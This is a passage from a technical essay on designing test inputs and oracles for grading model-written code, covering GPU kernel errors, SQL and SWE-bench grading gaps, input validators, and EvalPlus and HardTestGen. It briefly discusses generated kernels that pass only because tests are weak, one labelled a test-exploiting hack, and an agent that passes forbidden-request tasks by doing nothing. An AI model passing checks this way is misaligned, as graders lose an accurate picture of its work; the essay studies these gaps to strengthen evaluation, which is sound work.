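The 35 affected problems include 26 of the 100 with a single operation, 7 of the 100 that chain several operations, and 2 of the 50 that implement a whole neural network. Longer computations may be affected less often partly because their early steps change the range of values that later steps receive. If the first step multiplies the array by weights of both signs, the later steps receive negative numbers even when the input has none.

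Negating the inputs exposed more failures than either change of scale. Only about 30% of the failures it exposed also appeared on the rescaled inputs, so negation and rescaling mostly expose different errors.

### A formula that breaks far from zero

One of the kernels that failed on rescaled inputs normalises groups of numbers by subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This requires the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. GPT-5.5's kernel calculates the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, a common choice because it needs only one pass through the data.

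The formula works on the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The mean of the squares is 14/3 and the square of the mean is 4, so the formula gives 2/3. The definition gives the same answer, since the squared distances from the mean are 1, 0 and 1.

If we add a billion to each number, the distances stay the same and the variance is still 2/3. But the squares are now about 10¹⁸. Python stores numbers with a fractional part in double precision, and around 10¹⁸ the values this format can represent are 128 apart. The mean of the squares and the square of the mean each round to a multiple of 128, so their difference is also a multiple of 128 and can't be 2/3. For 1,000,000,001, 1,000,000,002 and 1,000,000,003, the formula returns 0.

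The failure comes on gradually as the numbers move away from zero.

| Numbers | Size of the squares | Gap between neighbouring doubles | Can the formula return about 2/3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | up to 9 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | Yes |
| The same plus 10⁶ | 10¹² | 0.0001 | Yes, to about three digits |
| The same plus 10⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 0.016 | Only roughly |
| The same plus 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 2 | No |
| The same plus 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 128 | No |

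Many kernels use single precision, which keeps about 7 significant digits instead of 16, and the formula starts to fail at much smaller inputs. The squares of 5,001, 5,002 and 5,003 are about 25 million, where neighbouring single-precision numbers are 2 apart, so the formula can return only even numbers.

The formula fails when the mean is much larger than the spread, so a test for this failure should add a large constant to every value in the array. None of the four versions in *KernelBench-Verified* does this. Multiplying the inputs by a large number would not reveal the failure. For one, two and three billion, the formula subtracts 4 × 10¹⁸ from about 4.67 × 10¹⁸, and the result is accurate to about 15 digits. Subtracting the mean before squaring avoids the problem but requires a second pass over the data.

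This makes the failure of GPT-5.5's kernel somewhat puzzling. The tolerance was 0.001, and the kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when they were multiplied by 3 and 0.089 when they were multiplied by 0.01. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error on the larger inputs to the growth of the two terms in the subtraction. But if the kernel averaged the inputs directly, multiplying them by 3 would multiply both the variance and its rounding error by about 9, so the normalised output would be about as accurate as before. The kernel first applies another function to the inputs and adds a constant, which changes the relation between mean and spread and may account for part of the error. The rescaled inputs did show that the kernel was unreliable, but the paper's explanation seems incomplete.

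The accuracy of an approximation can also depend on the size of the input. One kernel in *RESOLVE* replaces an exponential with a polynomial, and such a polynomial is accurate near one point and gets worse further away. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues' method tries to prove that two kernels are algebraically equal, and it could not classify this one. Whether the kernel is correct depends on how large the inputs get and how much error the task allows.

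### Sizes that hide an error

*The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a set of kernels built for studying how tests miss errors. The set has 16 correct kernels and 10 in which Sarkar planted a mistake of a kind that models are known to make. Because he planted the mistakes, the set is evidence of which errors a test can catch, but not of how often models make them.

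The most instructive mistake is in softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each number, then divides each result by their total. GPU kernels usually handle a row in a block whose length is a power of two, so a row of three numbers needs one padding value. That value should be minus infinity, because e to the power of minus infinity is 0. Sarkar's faulty kernel pads with 0 instead, which adds e⁰ = 1 to the total.

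A row of 256 numbers fills its block exactly, so it needs no padding and the output is right. In Sarkar's tests, the faulty kernel failed on 13 of 30 inputs of mixed sizes and on none of 10 inputs of regular sizes. In a companion paper, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026), the kernel passed on every input with sizes 128, 256 and 512. With sizes 1, 3 and 7, it failed in 62% of runs (five out of eight).

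Even at a size that needs padding, the error may be too small to notice. Its effect depends on how large the added 1 is relative to the rest of the total, which varies with the numbers in the row. The table shows what a padding value of 0 does to a few short rows, assuming a block of four.

| Row | Correct output | Output with the error | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 | the same | 0 |
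| 1, 2, 3 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 11, 12, 13 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | the same to five decimals | 0.000001 |
| −9, −8, −7 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0009 | 0.66 |

A tester who tried only 11, 12 and 13 would have missed the error despite choosing a good size. The most revealing row combines an awkward size with negative numbers.

Small sizes do not always reveal mistakes either. Another planted mistake is in attention, the operation by which a language model relates each word to the others. The faulty kernel omits a division by the square root of a dimension called D. When D is 1, that division changes nothing, so a test cannot detect the mistake. *The Correctness Illusion* lists this kernel as failing from D = 8 upwards.

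Sarkar's broader claim is harder to accept. According to the first paper, a conventional test at one fixed size accepts all nine faulty kernels from its main experiment. Yet five of them, including the GELU kernel missing its factor of one half and two kernels missing a square root, failed on 29 or 30 of the 30 inputs he tried. If almost every input reveals an error, testing at one fixed size can't explain why it was missed. Sarkar attributes the misses to a conventional tolerance larger than the error. If so, these five are examples of a loose tolerance, not of narrow inputs.

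Even that is uncertain, because the paper gives no array size, tolerance or test run for the conventional verdicts. Sarkar's other papers make it unlikely that an ordinary fixed-size test would have accepted these kernels. *Test-Input Generation* reports that every set of inputs it tried, including regular sizes, caught these five errors every time. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) reports that ordinary hand-picked tolerances flagged the GELU error in 96% of cases, a similar error in a function called SiLU in 95%, and one of the missing square roots in 100%. The softmax result doesn't depend on the disputed verdicts.

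Some kernels are meant to work at only one input size. For a problem with 64 channels (parallel layers of data), GPT-5.5 wrote a loop that runs at most 64 times. The fixed limit lets the compiler lay out every step in advance, and the kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. With 65 channels, it would skip the last one without reporting an error. Zhang and colleagues consider this legitimate because fast kernels rely on knowing the size, so they varied only the input values in their tests.

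A kernel that works at only one size is reasonable when the task promises that size, but in a general-purpose library it would have a serious bug. A test suite that varies only values will accept the kernel in both settings, and it will accept the faulty softmax at size 256. A suite that varies only sizes will accept the ReLU shortcut. Tests of a kernel meant for general use have to vary both values and sizes, including together.

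### When several conditions have to coincide

*Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) describes a bug of this kind in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. One of vLLM's kernels processes text in chunks, with several sequences packed one after another. A wrong memory offset corrupted the output, but only when three conditions held: a sequence carried over information from earlier text, it started partway through a chunk, and that chunk was too long for the kernel to handle in one piece. If each condition held for one input in ten, independently of the others, only one input in a thousand would trigger the bug.

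The existing test was unlikely to catch the bug. For most chunk sizes it allowed an error of 0.5 plus half the expected value, and it compared only one small slice of the output. It also didn't cover packed sequences in bf16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. The developers fixed the offset and tightened the tolerance, but a second bug in the same part of the code remained until a later release.

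Purely random numbers are especially unlikely to produce some combinations. Zhang and colleagues found a few questionable kernels among those that had passed all four versions of the inputs. One, by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, receives 32 lists of numbers, each already scaled to length 1, and must scale the whole collection to length 1. The collection's length is normally the square root of 32, so the kernel divides by that constant instead of calculating the actual length. If one list is all zeros, its length is 0 and the correct divisor is the square root of 31. Random inputs almost never include a list of zeros, although real data may.

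In another case, the size of the random input helped hide the error. The input is a 32,768 × 32,768 table of predictions and 32,768 labels, each 1 or −1. A correct kernel matches the labels to the columns, calculates a penalty for every cell, and returns the average. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote a kernel that matched the labels to the rows.

The mistake is obvious on a small table. If two rows both contain 0.9 and 0.1, and the labels are 1 and −1, the penalty for each cell is 1 minus the product of the prediction and the label, or zero if that is negative. The average penalty is 0.6 with the labels matched to columns and 1.0 with the labels matched to rows. But in a huge table of independent random numbers, every row and every column looks much the same, so the two averages agree within the tolerance. They still agree if the table is rescaled or negated, but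 would differ if the columns differed from one another.

A third kernel calculates running products along a row, and once the product reaches exactly zero, it stops and leaves the remaining outputs at zero. Zhang and colleagues count this as a hack that exploits the test inputs, but the kernel gives the right answer for every finite input, because zero times any finite number is zero. It differs from PyTorch only if an infinite or undefined value comes later in the row, so whether it is wrong depends on whether the input domain includes such values.

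*RESOLVE* uses a wider range of inputs to reach cases like these. Its ten families of test arrays include arrays with mostly zeros, tied values, awkward magnitudes, or sums that nearly cancel.

Some kernels pass on one run and fail on another with the same input. The order in which GPU threads run can vary between runs, and if one thread can read a piece of memory before another has finished writing it, the output depends on that order. Varying the input is not enough to test such a kernel, so a tester has to repeat the same input. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues do this while delaying selected threads, and they compare the outputs bit by bit.

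To test the method, the researchers had an AI agent plant timing faults in the kernels, which produced 143 faulty versions that ran. The method caught 92, and 90 of those gave varying outputs when rerun without any delays. Of the 51 it missed, 28 had a fault that never changed the final output. Real faults may be less obvious than planted ones. In three very large kernels that each run an entire model, the researchers found four previously unreported issues, and two cases in these kernels showed up only when they delayed threads.

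### Inputs that are whole databases or scenarios

Some functions, such as SQL queries, take an entire database as a single input, however many rows it has. SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and models often translate questions into it. The BIRD benchmark tests this by running the model's query and a reference query on a database and comparing the results.

Zhu and colleagues give an example from BIRD in which the task is to find the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. One query finds the smallest population and returns every country that has it. The other sorts the countries by population and returns the first. The two queries return the same result on most databases.

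| Database | Query that finds the minimum | Query that sorts and takes the first |
|---|---|---|
| All populations known and different | the smallest country | the smallest country |
| Two countries tie for smallest | both countries | one of them |
| One country's population is missing | the smallest known population | the country with the missing figure |

Zhu and colleagues consider both queries correct, since the question doesn't mention ties, so testing on a benchmark database with a tie would reject a correct query. The last row, by contrast, shows a plain error. SQLite, the database system that BIRD uses, places missing values first when it sorts in ascending order, so the second query would return a country whose population is missing. A database with complete figures can't reveal this error, however many countries it lists.

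The remedy is to run each query on several databases that differ in ways that expose wrong queries. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) proposes generating many random databases and keeping a small set that distinguishes the reference query from slightly altered copies of it. *SpreadsheetBench* (2024) similarly runs each solution to a spreadsheet task on several versions of the spreadsheet with different values. A solution that hardcodes the answer for one version, or assumes that the data always ends at a certain row, can pass on that version and fail on another.

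Missing values also caused a grading problem in SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. Zhu and colleagues describe a bug in seaborn, a Python charting library, where a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values couldn't handle missing data. A model's fix removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two lists then had different lengths. The fix passed because the only relevant test case had x and y values missing from the same rows.

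Suppose instead that x is 1, 2, missing, 4 and y is 10, missing, 30, 40. After the fix removes the missing values, x is 1, 2, 4 and y is 10, 30, 40. The lengths match, so there is no error, but the function may now pair 2 with 30, which came from a different row. The test had missing values in both columns, and they had to be in different rows to expose this mispairing.

An input may also be a whole conversation. τ-bench tests AI agents as customer-service staff, and for many tasks it compares the final state of a company's database with the expected one. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the database should not change. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, just as a ReLU kernel that returns its input passes tests on positive numbers. If each of these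 tasks were paired with one where the rules allowed the request, such as a refund on a refundable ticket, the agent would fail half of them.

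## Choosing valid inputs for the suite

The errors described so far appear only on particular inputs, such as a negative number, a row of three, or a column with a missing value. A person writing a suite rarely knows which input a function will get wrong. They can still cover the kinds of input on which plausible mistakes depend, and they can avoid testing anything the task doesn't require. One workable order is:

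1. Write down the input domain, including every limit that the task statement gives or implies.
2. Turn it into a validity check, a short program that accepts inputs in the domain and rejects all others.
3. Divide the domain into classes within which a correct function does the same kind of thing.
4. Take an ordinary input from each class, plus boundary inputs from its edges.
5. Add random inputs, then adversarial ones, meaning inputs designed to break a particular wrong solution.

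The first two steps mostly keep the suite from rejecting correct functions, and the other three keep it from accepting wrong ones. *AutoCode* (2025), which describes a system for setting contest problems, divides the work the same way between a validator, which checks whether inputs are valid, and a generator, which produces them.

### Inputs the task doesn't cover

Suppose the task is to compute the mean of a non-empty list of numbers. Given an empty list, one function returns 0, a second raises an error, and a third returns "not a number". A suite that expects 0 for the empty list fails the second and third functions, even though the task doesn't specify what to do with an empty list. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* gives a harder example, a problem that requires ordering items so that each comes after the ones it depends on. The problem statement guarantees that there are no circular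 dependencies. If a test input violates that guarantee, no right answer exists, and a correct program might print anything or never stop.

A precondition is a condition that an input must meet. Liu and colleagues wrote preconditions for 83 of HumanEval's 164 tasks when they extended the benchmark. Each precondition is an assertion, a line of code such as `assert n > 0` that stops the program if the condition is false. Their generator, EvalPlus, discards any input that fails an assertion. The other 81 tasks have no preconditions, presumably because many of them accept any value of the right type. For example, a function that measures the length of a string accepts any string.

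When a task statement is vague, someone has to decide which inputs are valid. For example, if the statement doesn't mention zero, leaving zero out of the suite may let a wrong function pass, while including it may fail a correct one. Leaving it out is usually better when the grade is supposed to reflect what the model was asked to do.

Some collections of contest problems contain many invalid inputs. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) checked the tests for 2,000 problems in several collections and found that only 71% of the CodeContests tests were valid, compared with 82% for TACO and 97% for HardTests. The figure was 99.7% for *CodeContests+* (2025), which rebuilt the CodeContests tests using generator and validator programs.

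Invalid inputs can also make a suite look stricter than it is. When Shi and colleagues removed the invalid inputs from the tests for 1,000 CodeContests+ problems, the share of wrong programs that the tests caught fell from 82.18% to 82.08%, because a few wrong programs had failed only on those inputs. The effect was tiny because nearly all the inputs were valid, but it could be much larger in a collection where more than a quarter are invalid.

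### Writing the validity check

*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) shows an input check for a problem about a tree, a network in which exactly one route joins any two points, or nodes. The check requires between 2 and 100,000 nodes and one fewer connection than nodes. It rejects a connection from a node to itself, a repeated connection, and any connection that closes a loop. It also confirms that all the nodes are joined, that each node's value is between 1 and 10¹⁸, and that nothing follows the last value. The check flagged two existing test cases, one of which contained a 0.

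Checking only the range of each number would have caught that 0 but accepted a network with a loop. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, have a language model write these checks and tell it to verify anything a problem "guarantees". In one of their examples, the input is a set of sticks that cannot form a polygon, and the task is to find the shortest extra stick that would make one possible. Lengths of 3, 4 and 5 are in range but form a triangle, so the input is invalid. The check has to confirm that the longest stick is at least as long as the others combined, as with 3, 4 and 8.

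Some conditions take too much computation to check. Another problem used by He and colleagues starts from a hidden ordering of the numbers from 1 to n. The input gives, for each position, the sum of the earlier numbers that are smaller than the number there, and the task is to recover the ordering. Checking whether a list of sums could come from such an ordering means solving the problem, so they skip the check. They generate a random ordering and calculate the sums from it, which guarantees that the input is valid.

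The validity check can wrongly accept illegal inputs or reject legal ones. To find such mistakes, Shi and colleagues have a model test the check with illegal inputs, such as a list longer than the maximum, and unusual legal ones, such as a list of length 1. The model then repairs any mistakes it finds. People had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems where checking a guarantee in the problem statement is itself a difficult computation. *CodeSpecBench* (2026) tests written preconditions in a similar way, with up to 50 valid and 50 invalid inputs per problem, using an online judge to decide which inputs are valid.

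Using the function being graded to decide which inputs are valid is risky. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) does this: if the function crashes on an input, the method treats the input as invalid and asks a model to repair it. The paper acknowledges that this may discard valid inputs, but it does not assume access to a trusted solution that could show whether the input or the function is at fault. If a mean function crashes on lists of length 1, for example, the suite would lose the inputs that expose the bug. When the task statement defines which inputs are valid, the validity check should depend only on that statement.

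### Classes and boundaries

The rules in a task statement usually suggest the classes. If a function applies one postage rate up to 100 grams and another above that, each weight range is a class, and 100 grams is a boundary.

*CornerCase* (2026), which tests implementations of network protocols, uses a model to derive boundary values from each rule in the specification. For a number that must be between 0 and 255, the model can produce −1, 0, 1, 254, 255 and 256. The values −1 and 256 are invalid, so they belong in a suite only if the problem statement specifies what the function must do with them, such as raise an error.

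Numbers with a fractional part need more care than whole numbers, which have obvious neighbours. Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar (2026), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software*, had models rewrite formulas and checked whether each rewrite was equivalent to the original. Where a formula switches from one calculation to another, they tested the threshold and the nearest representable number on each side. They also drew equal numbers of random values from five ranges of magnitude. Without that step, small values would hardly ever appear, since only about one in a million numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and a million is below 1.

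A set of input sizes can look varied and still miss the boundaries. *AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) runs every new GPU kernel through five stages and rejects it at the first failure.

| Stage | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Smoke test | One small input |
| Size sweep | 8 to 10 sizes in three number formats |
| Numerical stability | Awkward values, such as rows of large identical numbers for softmax |
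| Repeatability | The same input three times, with outputs identical to the last bit |
| Edge cases | Sizes such as 1,023, 1,537 and 4,097 |

Jaber and Jaber credit the size sweep with catching errors in the part of an array left over after the kernel divides it into equal blocks. For matrix multiplication, though, every dimension in the sweep is a multiple of 128, and their starting kernel uses blocks of 128 by 128, so nothing is left over. Only the last stage, which uses sizes of 1,023, 1,537, and 4,097, can find such an error in that kernel.

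### EvalPlus: a few good inputs, then many variations

Writing hundreds of inputs by hand is slow, so researchers automate it. EvalPlus starts by giving ChatGPT a task's reference solution, a few existing inputs, and an instruction to write more inputs that are difficult or unusual. Three such prompts produce about 30 inputs, called seeds, for each task. ChatGPT can meet conditions that random generation rarely would, such as a requirement that a string read the same backwards.

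Asking a model for a thousand inputs was too slow and expensive in 2023, so EvalPlus produces the rest by mutation. It picks a seed at random, changes it slightly, and checks the result against the precondition. If the new input is valid, EvalPlus adds it to the pool and may change it again later. It stops after 1,000 new inputs or one hour, whichever comes first.

The changes depend on the data type, so a list of numbers remains a list of numbers.

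| Type | Change |
|---|---|
| Number | Add or subtract 1 |
| True or false | Choose one at random |
| String | Remove, repeat or alter a part |
| List | Remove or repeat an item, or insert or substitute an altered one |
| Dictionary | Remove an entry, alter its value, or add an entry with an altered key |

EvalPlus also collects fragments of earlier inputs and reuses them. This can expose errors like the one in ChatGPT's function for task 58, which sometimes returned the common elements of two lists out of order. The function gave the right answer for [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2]. But if a single mutation copies the 8 into the second list, the common elements become 2, 3 and 8, and the function returns them in the wrong order, as [8, 2, 3].

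Mutation is less effective when the input that reveals a bug is far from every seed. Adding 1 repeatedly takes a long time to get from 10 to a million, and random edits to a list are unlikely to sort it. Seed quality therefore matters a great deal. The precondition matters too, because a type-aware mutation can easily make a valid input invalid, for example by putting a sorted list out of order.

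### HardTestGen: programs that write the inputs

Contest problems often need inputs with 100,000 numbers or more, which a language model can't reliably write out. HardTestGen, the system that produced HardTests, has a model write programs that generate these inputs. It uses four kinds of input.

| Kind | How HardTestGen produces it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model writes short inputs similar to the examples in the statement | 10 |
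| Range-based | A program draws random values within the stated limits | 20 |
| Stratified | A separate program for each category of output, such as "Yes" and "No" | 10 per category |
| Adversarial | The model imagines flawed solutions and writes a program for each situation that would break one | 10 per situation |

When the output falls into categories, stratified inputs replace range-based ones. If only unusual inputs produce "Yes", the answer to nearly all random inputs may be "No", and a program that always prints "No" would pass. The adversarial inputs test for mishandled special cases as well as slow algorithms. In one problem, a program must decide whether a whole number from 1 to 100 is the sum of two positive even numbers. A program that answers "Yes" for every even number is wrong only on 2, so the model writes a generator that always returns 2.

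He and colleagues use a tree to explain why large random inputs aren't enough. The task is to add up the distances from every node to the root, the node at the top. A slow program walks from each node to the root separately, so its running time depends on how deep the tree is. Suppose a generator builds a tree of 100,000 nodes by attaching each new node to a random earlier one. The average node is about 11 steps from the root, so the slow program finishes after about 1.1 million steps. If the nodes instead form a single chain, the program needs about 5 billion steps and exceeds the time limit. Both trees are valid and the same size, but a random generator will practically never produce the chain.

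The same thing happened with a program that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote for an AtCoder problem. The input is a row of heights, and the task is to find the longest run of moves to the right that never goes up. The program tries every starting point separately. With random heights, it averages less than one move per starting point, so it is fast enough to pass. It timed out when He and colleagues gave it 100,000 heights in descending order.

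The generators need checking too, as another of their examples shows. The task is to turn a number n into a larger or equal number m, at most 500 million, by repeatedly multiplying by 2 or 3. The function returns the smallest number of steps, or −1 if it can't be done. The generator for possible cases picks n up to 100 million and multiplies it up to 20 times. It stops once the result exceeds 500 million, but still returns that result. In the code as printed, nearly nine in ten outputs would be too large, so ten runs would leave about one valid input. The direct inputs cover this class well enough here, but a grader should count how many inputs in each class pass the validity check.

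A subtler weakness is that the generator for impossible cases always chooses an m that isn't a multiple of n. Going from 1 to 5 is also impossible, although 5 is a multiple of 1, because no product of 2s and 3s equals 5. A wrong function could return −1 if m isn't a multiple of n, and otherwise count the 2s and 3s in m/n and ignore any other factors. It would pass all the stratified inputs and all ten direct ones. The adversarial inputs would catch it, but only by luck. One of their generators, meant to slow down exhaustive searches, pairs an n from 1 to 5 with an m above 400 million, and m is a multiple of n nearly half the time. There should have been two classes of impossible inputs, one where m isn't a multiple of n and one where it is but m/n has a prime factor other than 2 or 3.

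He et al. measured what each kind of input adds by grading programs with part of the suite and then with all of it. They report precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, so the share of accepted programs that are wrong is 100% minus precision.

| Source of the programs | Direct inputs only | With range-based or stratified inputs | With adversarial inputs too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58% | 35% | 21% |
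| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 47% | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 9% | 7% |
| People | 37% | 23% | 21% |

These figures give equal weight to four levels of difficulty. The share of correct programs that the suite rejected rose by less than two percentage points in every row. The suite gets both larger and more varied from left to right, so the effects of its size and variety can't be separated using this table. Input size probably explains much of the first improvement, since 30% of the models' wrong programs failed for being too slow, compared with 15% of people's.

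### Seven ways to test a kernel

Sarkar compared seven ways of choosing inputs on the 10 faulty and 16 correct kernels described earlier, running every kernel eight times with each method. The regular sizes were 128, 256 and 512, the boundary sizes were 1, 3 and 7, and the default was a mixture. The values were random numbers between −10 and 10, except in the last two rows of the table.

| Method | Runs of faulty kernels that failed | Runs of correct kernels that failed |
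|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes | 64% | 0% |
| Default mixture | 71% | 0% |
| 32-bit numbers only | 74% | 0% |
| 16-bit numbers only | 74% | 2% |
| Boundary sizes | 78% | 0% |
| 5% of values replaced by zero, infinity or NaN | 94% | 73% |
| Adversarial values | 99% | 94% |

NaN, or "not a number", is the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. Adding anything to NaN gives NaN, so a correct kernel and the trusted version will both often return NaN when they receive one. Sarkar's test program counted any NaN in the output as a failure without checking whether the trusted version had returned the same thing. The adversarial values mixed zeros, tiny numbers, huge numbers, ordinary numbers, and infinities or NaNs, so they caused this failure on most runs.

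The 99% therefore greatly overstates how well the test catches faults. A faulty kernel also returns NaN when it receives one, and the test counts that as catching the fault. Since correct kernels failed almost as often as faulty ones, a failure on these inputs is very weak evidence that a kernel is faulty. To fix this, a tester could accept a NaN wherever the trusted version also returns one, or leave out infinities and NaNs if the task doesn't require the kernel to handle them. Until the test program is fixed, Sarkar recommends using boundary sizes to pass or fail kernels and adversarial values only to investigate suspicious ones.

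Boundary sizes outperform regular sizes by more than the rates of 78% and 64% suggest, because five of the ten faulty kernels fail on almost any input, which keeps every rate at 50% or above. On the other five, boundary sizes caught the fault in 22 of 40 runs and regular sizes in 11. These rates are for single runs, but a suite fails a kernel if any run fails. By that standard, the eight boundary runs caught all ten faulty kernels, as did the eight default runs, while the regular sizes never caught the two softmax kernels with faulty padding. A few awkward sizes in the mixture were enough to catch every planted fault, although ten kernels are too few to show that this holds generally.

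### Searching for large rounding errors

Extreme values are more useful when a tester chooses them for a particular calculation. If a function adds 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶ in that order, the right answer is 1, but ordinary double-precision arithmetic gives 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding. Randomly chosen numbers rarely cancel in this way.

Nguyen and colleagues had language models search for such inputs in 21 numerical programs. The search starts from the best random input, fixes some of its numbers, and asks a model for values of the others that would increase the error. It measures the error by repeating the calculation with 256-bit numbers, keeps the best input so far, and continues for up to an hour.

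The best of four models found the largest error on nine programs. FPGen, an established tool that analyses a program's code to find inputs that cause large errors, did so on nine others, and the results were similar on three. The comparison favours the models somewhat, since it sets the best of four against a single tool. Random search did far worse and found no error on eight programs. These included three summation programs for which both FPGen and at least one model found inputs that produced an error as large as the answer itself.

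A large error doesn't always mean the function is wrong. A task that just asks for the sum of a list presumably allows straightforward summation, which fails on 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶. Relative error also becomes very large when the correct answer is close to zero, which is how one model reached an error of 10¹⁸ on a program for weighted deviations. Inputs from such a search belong in the suite only if the task requires accuracy on them.

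### Fifty inputs for new Codeforces problems

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* compares several of these generators on 63 wrong Codeforces programs that had all passed the sample tests. It measures how many of the programs each generator's inputs would catch, counting only valid inputs. The generators that used a model all used Claude Opus 4.8.

| Source of inputs | Caught with 1 input | With 10 | With 50 |
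|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 22% | 73% | 95% |
| CodeContests+ method | 21% | 64% | 81% |
| EvalPlus-style mutation | 12% | 52% | 71% |
| CodeContests mutation | 8% | 33% | 51% |
| Simple random generator | 18% | 32% | 45% |
| Official samples | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The official samples score zero by construction. The two mutation methods probably do worse here than in their original settings. The CodeContests method normally starts from private tests as well as samples, but these problems have only samples. EvalPlus relies on data types, but contest programs read plain text, so the researchers had to guess which parts were numbers.

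With 50 inputs, the agent's lead over the CodeContests+ method is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 33. With 20 inputs, the interval includes zero. The percentages cover only wrong programs that at least one generator caught, so the agent's true rate is probably below the measured 95%. At least one generator other than the agent also caught each of the 63 programs, so the other generators' inputs, run together, would have caught them all.

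The agent may do well because it can write programs and test ideas. In the AtCoder audit, agents enumerated tiny cases, built extreme shapes such as chains and stars, and wrote their own wrong solutions to find inputs where the outputs differed from the reference's. To separate the effect of working as an agent from that of the underlying model, the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the same job on 62 wrong programs, once as an agent and once with a single request. The agent's 50 inputs caught 90% of the programs, and the single request's 50 caught 67%. A mix of 50 inputs from four separate requests caught 79%, so about half of the agent's advantage could come from more varied inputs.

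### The leap-year function

If the leap-year task doesn't give a range of years, the grader has to choose one. The years 1583 to 9999 are a cautious choice, because 1583 was the first full year of the Gregorian calendar and four digits cover any ordinary use. The validity check accepts only whole numbers in that range, so it rejects 0, −4 and the text "2024". It also rejects 1500, so that a function doesn't fail for using the Julian rule for early dates.

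The leap-year rule divides these years into four classes: years not divisible by 4, years divisible by 4 but not by 100, years divisible by 100 but not by 400, and years divisible by 400. The suite includes one year from each class (2022, 2024, 2200 and 2000), plus the first and last valid years, 1583 and 9999.

Random years should be drawn from each class separately, because only one year in 400 belongs to the last class. With a trusted reference solution, though, a grader can test all 8,417 years in this domain in well under a second. A short list is still useful because a person can check every answer by hand. The last step is to imagine wrong functions that would pass on the six years chosen so far and add years that would catch them, in this case 2400 and 1700.

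| Year | Leap year? | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | Ordinary leap year; catches a function that always returns false |
| 2022 | No | Ordinary year; being even, it also catches a function that checks divisibility by 2 |
| 2200 | No | Catches a function with no century rule, or with 200 in place of 400 |
| 2000 | Yes | Catches a function that excludes every century year |
| 2400 | Yes | Catches a function that treats 2000 as the only exception, or has 1,000 in place of 400 |
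| 1700 | No | Catches a function that follows the British calendar, which was Julian until 1752 |
| 1583 | No | First year of the domain; catches a function that accepts only years after 1583 |
| 9999 | No | Last year of the domain; catches a function that counts the days to the next 1 January using Python's date type, which has no year 10000 |

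## Establishing the expected outputs and comparing results

A person can check the eight leap-year answers against the calendar rule in a minute. HumanEval+ has about 125,000 test cases, which is too many to work out by hand, but every input still needs an expected output or some other oracle. If an expected output is wrong, the suite fails correct functions and may pass functions that make the same mistake.

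### One reference solution

The easiest method is to run a reference solution on every input and treat its outputs as correct. Liu and colleagues did this for HumanEval+, but first they rewrote the benchmark's reference solutions and compared the new versions with the originals. They found 18 defects in the originals, affecting 11% of the tasks. Ten were logic errors, five were mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three made the solution too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

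One of the logic errors is in task 124, which is to check whether a date is valid. The reference rejects a date `if month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`. The programmer evidently meant to reject days below 1 or above 30 in 30-day months. But Python groups "and" before "or", so the line rejects any day above 30 in any month, including valid dates such as 31 December 1999.

None of HumanEval's original test cases exposed this error, so it did no harm while the suite stayed small. Seven days of the year are the 31st of a month, so ten valid dates drawn at random have about an 18% chance of including one, and 764 are practically certain to. If Liu and colleagues had added that many dates without fixing the reference, their suite would have failed every correct function for this task.

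*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) points out that a reference solution also can't show that an input is valid. The solution may return something for an invalid input, and if that output goes into the suite, every other function has to match whatever the reference happened to return.

### Agreement among several solutions

A second solution can expose errors in the first. He et al. collected up to eight human-written solutions for each contest problem, favouring the more reliable sources, and ran them on every generated input. If two solutions gave equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, the researchers accepted the shared outputs as the expected ones.

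This rule removes solutions that are badly wrong, but it can miss subtle errors. Suppose one leap-year function uses the full rule and another checks only divisibility by 4. They agree on 99.25% of years, well above the threshold. If the suite keeps only the years on which they agree, it loses years like 1900 and 2100, which would expose the second function's error. If it keeps every year and uses the second function's outputs, it marks correct functions as wrong.

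Requiring all the solutions to agree has a similar drawback. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* keeps a test case only if every accepted solution finishes and gives the same output. One faulty solution therefore removes the inputs that expose its fault. At least 4.4% of the accepted AtCoder submissions in the audit described earlier were wrong. At that rate, a panel of eight has about a 30% chance of including a faulty program. A majority vote keeps the input as long as most of the panel gets it right.

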